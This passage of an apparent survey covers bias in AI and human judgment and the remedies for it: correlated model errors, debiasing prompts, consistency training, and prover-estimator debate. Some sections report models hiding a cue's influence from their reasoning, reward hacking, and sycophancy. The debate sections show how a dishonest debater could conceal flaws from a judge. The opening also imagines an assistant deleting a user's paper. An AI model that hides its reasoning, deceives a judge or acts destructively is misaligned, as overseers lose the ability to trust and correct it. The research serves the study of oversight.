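The most direct approach is to assume a particular bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. If the observer instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure, they may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night,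 and an assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

A known bias can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot learn which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference, but only to an observer who already knows that they are optimistic.

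Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then added one of two assumptions. The first is that the observer already knows the person's goals in some tasks and can learn the biases from those tasks. The second is that the person is close to rational, so the observer starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

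They tested both versions on 12 simulated people who moved around a grid containing rewards and penalties. Some of these people looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network learned how each person planned and inferred what the person wanted. The score is the reward obtained by acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum:

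| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Biases are unknown, but goals are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases are unknown, but the person is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Biases are unknown, with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

The last two rows show the theorem's effect in practice. Both use the same learning method and behaviour, but without the rational starting point, the network could not distinguish a good planner with one goal from a terrible planner with the opposite goal.

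Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. The neural network planned imprecisely, which lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. For a simulated person with no biases, an exact planning model scored 98.1%, while learning from known goals scored 86.9%. The exact model also did better with the person who gave in to temptation without foreseeing it, scoring 96.1% against 91.1%. But it failed badly with some of the noisy people, scoring 8.7% with one who was otherwise rational.

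Better neural planners could reduce this drawback. The assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks may be harder to defend outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues call it very strong, because real people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who is too cautious with money may be overconfident about deadlines, and using biases learned from their investments to infer what they want at work would then give wrong answers.

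## Reducing systematic errors

Detecting a bias doesn't remove it, and the most familiar cure for unreliable judgment, averaging, works only on noise. If n independent judgments all have bias b and standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of their average is:

b² + σ²/n

For the essay judge with a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging ten judgments lowers the mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.014, but averaging more judgments can't lower it below 0.01.

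Averaging scores from a varied panel of judges can reduce bias, but only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. If half of them score essays 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, the biases cancel.

### Several estimates from one model

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second guess and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether language models benefit from giving five weighted estimates in a single answer. One question was how likely a keen birdwatcher was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

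The five estimates aren't independent, because each becomes part of the input for the next. In 45 tests planned in advance, only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang considered meaningful, and it was harmful. After reading that something had happened, gpt-oss-120b gave it a lower probability if it had to list several estimates. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the harm came from asking for weights, not from how the estimates were combined.

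### Mistakes that different models share

Using several models reduces errors less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

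The overlap was larger still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

Some of this agreement comes from flawed test questions, which *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found among those that all 37 of its models got "wrong". Models may also agree because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but a panel of them would still vote for the wrong answer.

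Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of r, then n judges are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

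| Task (1,000 items each) | Independent judges the panel was worth | Panel's accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparing sentences, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the first set, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the right answers. Switching to the best single model isn't a complete solution either, because identifying that model requires an answer key.

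*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available judge models, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a judge model answers 80% of questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model answers 70% correctly. Both models are right on 65% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the weaker model scores 65 + 9 = 74%. If they gave the same answer to only a third of those questions, it would score 70%, its true accuracy.

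Kim and colleagues found this inflation in real tests, especially when the judge and the other model came from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

### Warnings and blinding

The easiest way to try to reduce bias itself is to add a warning to the prompt. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini and two larger open models. The prompts greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, raising a measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. However, accuracy on judgment biases such as anchoring fell by 4.4 points. This may be because a model can ignore an option's position without knowing how much it would have affected the answer, but to correct for an anchor, the model must estimate how far the anchor moved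 its answer.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how well models can ignore what they have read. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average difference in log-odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7:

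| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those the model would have given without the information. For example, Qwen became more likely to answer "yes" to everyone. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men when given no instruction, but favoured women when told to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

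A more effective method is to ask a second copy of the model that never receives the person's race or gender, so neither can affect its answer. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for doing this, but the models used it in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender. Their requests to the copy also often revealed the person's gender through pronouns. Software that removes the information every time wouldn't depend on the model choosing to use a tool. However, it would still have to identify what to remove, and the copy would keep any bias unrelated to race and gender.

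A similar approach may work for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which rephrasing a user's statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. For example, "I'm sure the answer is B" would become "Is the answer B?"

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Huang and colleagues identified directions in the activations that corresponded to biases and subtracted them as the model answered. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%. Llama's general abilities barely changed, but Qwen lost up to 19 points on other tests when the researchers targeted judgment biases.

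### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training tries to make a model give the same answer with or without a cue that shouldn't matter. Researchers record the model's answer to a plain question. They then add a cue, such as a user's suggestion, and train the model to give its original answer anyway, so they don't need to know the right one.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used this method on GPT-3.5. They trained it only on questions that came with a suggested answer, then tested it on new questions with that cue and eight other sources of bias. As a control, they trained another copy on its own answers to questions without cues. Most rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and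 the order of two answers show how often the model changed its answer.

| Source of bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
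| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained sources | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The gain carried over to several biases absent from the training data, but hardly at all to answer order. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no separate text for the model to learn to ignore. Training also reduced arguments that were logically sound but supported a biased answer, from 27.2% to 15.1% of responses on MMLU. Such arguments would be hard to catch by checking individual steps.

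*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one that trains the model's internal activations to stay the same whether or not a cue is present. With either method, Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion on about 80% of questions, up from 68%, with no loss of general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2% with the first method and to 86.7% with the second.

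#### Hiding the influence

Training a model to reproduce its original response also teaches it not to mention the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when models still followed a cue after standard consistency training, they mentioned it much less often. This made the remaining errors harder to detect by reading the models' reasoning.

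Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the final choice. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 40% of its runs with the cue and 5% without it. Each run with the cue then gets this reward:

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

A run that gives the suggested answer has T = 1 and receives a reward of −0.21. Any other run has T = 0 and receives +0.14. Training therefore makes the suggested answer less common until the two rates match and both rewards are zero. The model is free to discuss the cue in its reasoning.

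Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. Standard training reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching lowered the average effect for GPT OSS. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention cues, although GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. Rate matching required far more computation per question, but it worked with as few as 64 questions, whereas standard training needed about 2,000.

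#### Ignoring good hints too

Training a model to resist misleading hints can also make it ignore correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for this effect using four versions of consistency training on two small models. They gave the models hints on questions the models had got wrong without help. Before training, the models followed more than half of both the correct and the wrong hints. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

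This result follows from the training objective, which a model can fully satisfy by ignoring the cue. Ignoring it made sense in the training data, where the cue was right about 20% of the time, roughly the accuracy of guessing on questions with four or five options. But real users often know something relevant, so an unsure model should sometimes adopt their suggestions, which a model trained to ignore suggestions won't do.

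The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Varying the position during training, as Chua and colleagues had done, changed where the protection worked. Rate matching depended much less on position in Llama, the larger of the two models.

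Consistency training can also strengthen a bias that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that reward various kinds of agreement. Most methods usually reduced reward hacking. But in sycophantic models, each method increased sycophancy more often than not and reduced it in only 12–42% of runs.

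Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency weakens behaviour that varies easily between prompts and reinforces behaviour that is already stable. If so, such pressure is a poor remedy for an error like Jev's 500 identical wrong answers, which are already consistent. Irpan and colleagues also note that their methods assume the model behaves well when there is no cue.

### Rewarding sound steps

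Rewarding only the final answer also rewards faulty arguments that happen to reach the correct answer. In the earlier example, 10% of responses initially were faulty arguments of this kind and 30% were sound arguments. The faulty share then grew to about 25%.

Suppose a checker withholds the reward whenever it finds a faulty step, and it finds one in four fifths of the faulty responses. Before training, 32% of responses still earn a reward, including 2% with faulty arguments, so after training faulty arguments make up about 2/32, or 6%, of responses. This is a large improvement, but the checker can't recognise the faults that remain. If it often overlooks missing conditions, for example, training will favour arguments that omit them.

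In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct social stereotypes in the middle of its reasoning. They tested existing models by inserting a biased first step, such as the claim that chief executives must be dominant. The models wrote words such as "wait" or "but" in 12–33% of cases, but they usually still reached a biased conclusion. For training, they paired a biased continuation with a corrected one and made the corrected one more likely, without changing the text before the biased step.

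The final model averaged 81.7% over six tests of social bias and two of general reasoning, compared with 77.5% for the best of four existing models. Asking the models to review their answers lowered the existing models' averages by 6.5 to 13.5 points and raised the final model's average by 0.4 points.

Training on examples of unbiased and corrected answers alone gave an average of 80.6%. Training on the part of the reasoning after the biased step raised this to 80.8%, and two further rounds of practice on the model's own corrections accounted for the rest of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from scoring particular parts of the reasoning. The tests don't show whether the gain carries over to biases such as anchoring or framing, which can shift an answer without producing an obviously bad step.

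Song and colleagues report in their survey that biases researchers have reduced in one context often return in another, which is a reason for caution with all these methods.

### Helping human judges

Researchers can also collect and combine human ratings more carefully. AISI lists several options, mostly as open questions: weighting ratings by confidence, pooling them, letting raters discuss them, giving raters more time and providing AI assistance.

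Confidence weighting gives more influence to raters who are less noisy. Suppose two unbiased raters have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. A plain average has a squared error of 0.025. Weighting each rater by one divided by their variance gives the first a weight of 0.9 and lowers the error to 0.009.

Weighting raters by confidence works only if confidence reflects accuracy. If the first rater scores every answer 0.2 too high and the second is unbiased, the plain average has a bias of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.035. The weighted average has a bias of 0.18 and a squared error of about 0.041. Weighting reduces the noise but increases the total error, because it favors the more consistent rater, who is also the biased one.

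Pooling more raters has the same limit as averaging more judgments. Discussion could do better if one rater has noticed a flaw and can explain it to the others. But it can also spread one rater's mistake through the group, so the ratings are no longer independent. AISI cites research showing that discussion can have a large effect on a group's accuracy, but it is unknown whether discussion improves the training of AI systems.

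Giving raters more time means collecting fewer ratings, which can be worthwhile if reflection reduces bias. With a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 quick ratings have a squared error of 0.0104. If taking four times as long halved the bias, 25 slow ratings would have an error of 0.0041. AISI also lists as an open question whether reflection has this effect on people who judge AI outputs.

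An AI assistant can point out problems that a rater would miss, but the rater may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Following bad advice is a greater risk when the assistant makes the same mistake as the model under review, because a rater who trusts the assistant will approve that mistake. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often.

### Debate and hidden flaws

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another criticises it. The judge only needs to settle the point they end up disagreeing on. For example, one system might write a long program and the other might claim that one of its functions gives a wrong result. After a few exchanges, the dispute might come down to which version of a software library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the whole program.

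This method can fail if an argument has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

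At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If they challenge a true claim, the dishonest debater can defend it. If they happen to challenge a false one, the dishonest debater can divide its range into ten smaller ones and present the same problem again. The judge never sees a specific mistake and may accept the false answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last and smallest one.

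Suppose an argument has ten claims and one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be sure that the whole argument fails. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error in that round will be about 1 point. The prover therefore gains little from hiding the flaw.

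#### What the proof requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without much more computation than the prover uses.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its claims cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that requires all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10.

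A high ρ weakens the reward for honesty. The guaranteed average reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of smaller claims. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The protocol therefore has trouble with correct arguments that depend on many uncertain claims all being true. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so each step can contain only a few.

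The July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The theorem assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly. Debate can keep a dishonest system from hiding a flaw among claims that nobody can check, but a bias in the final human judgment would still affect the result.

#### Experiments with people

AISI describes human debate experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity. It lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which interpretation would help it. Cross-examination of this kind is possible with an AI system but only roughly with a person, and AISI asks whether human experiments can reproduce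 the benefit.

AISI also says that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate in practice, and proposes trying it with people. The proof shows that better rules can, in theory, remove one way of deceiving a judge, but it does not show how well people would apply those rules.

### Which errors each remedy changes

The remedies affect different parts of the error, and some create new errors:

| Remedy | Effect on noise | Effect on bias | Error that may remain or appear |
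|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging one model's independent runs | Large reduction | None | The same bias, with more apparent certainty |
| Voting among different models | Some reduction | Reduces only biases that differ | Unanimous wrong answers |
| Warning in the prompt | Not its purpose | Depends on the bias | Answers shift for everyone, or the bias reverses |
| Hiding the biasing information | Not its purpose | Removes the effect of what is hidden | Biases from everything else |
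| Consistency training | Can reduce variation between prompts | Large reduction for the trained cue, less for others | Good hints ignored, or influence no longer mentioned |
| Rewarding sound steps | Not its main purpose | Should reduce faults that the checker recognises | Faults that it misses |
| Weighting by confidence | Reduction if confidence is accurate | None, or an increase | More influence for confident people who are wrong |
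| Debate | Unclear | Should expose some hidden flaws | The judge's own bias on the final point |

Remedies from earlier sections have similar limits. The Bayesian correction for overestimates needs a good prior, and running code helps only with problems a program can solve. Training against a bettor can produce credences that are consistent with each other but don't match the facts. The Go programs that learned to resist one ring attack still lost to variations of it.

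A drop in the original error is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing consistency training with correct cues as well as wrong ones, and with cues in new positions. Christian and Mazor test warnings by comparing the model with a blind copy, which is stricter than checking whether the differences between groups have shrunk. In their comparison, the instructions not to discriminate made both models worse.
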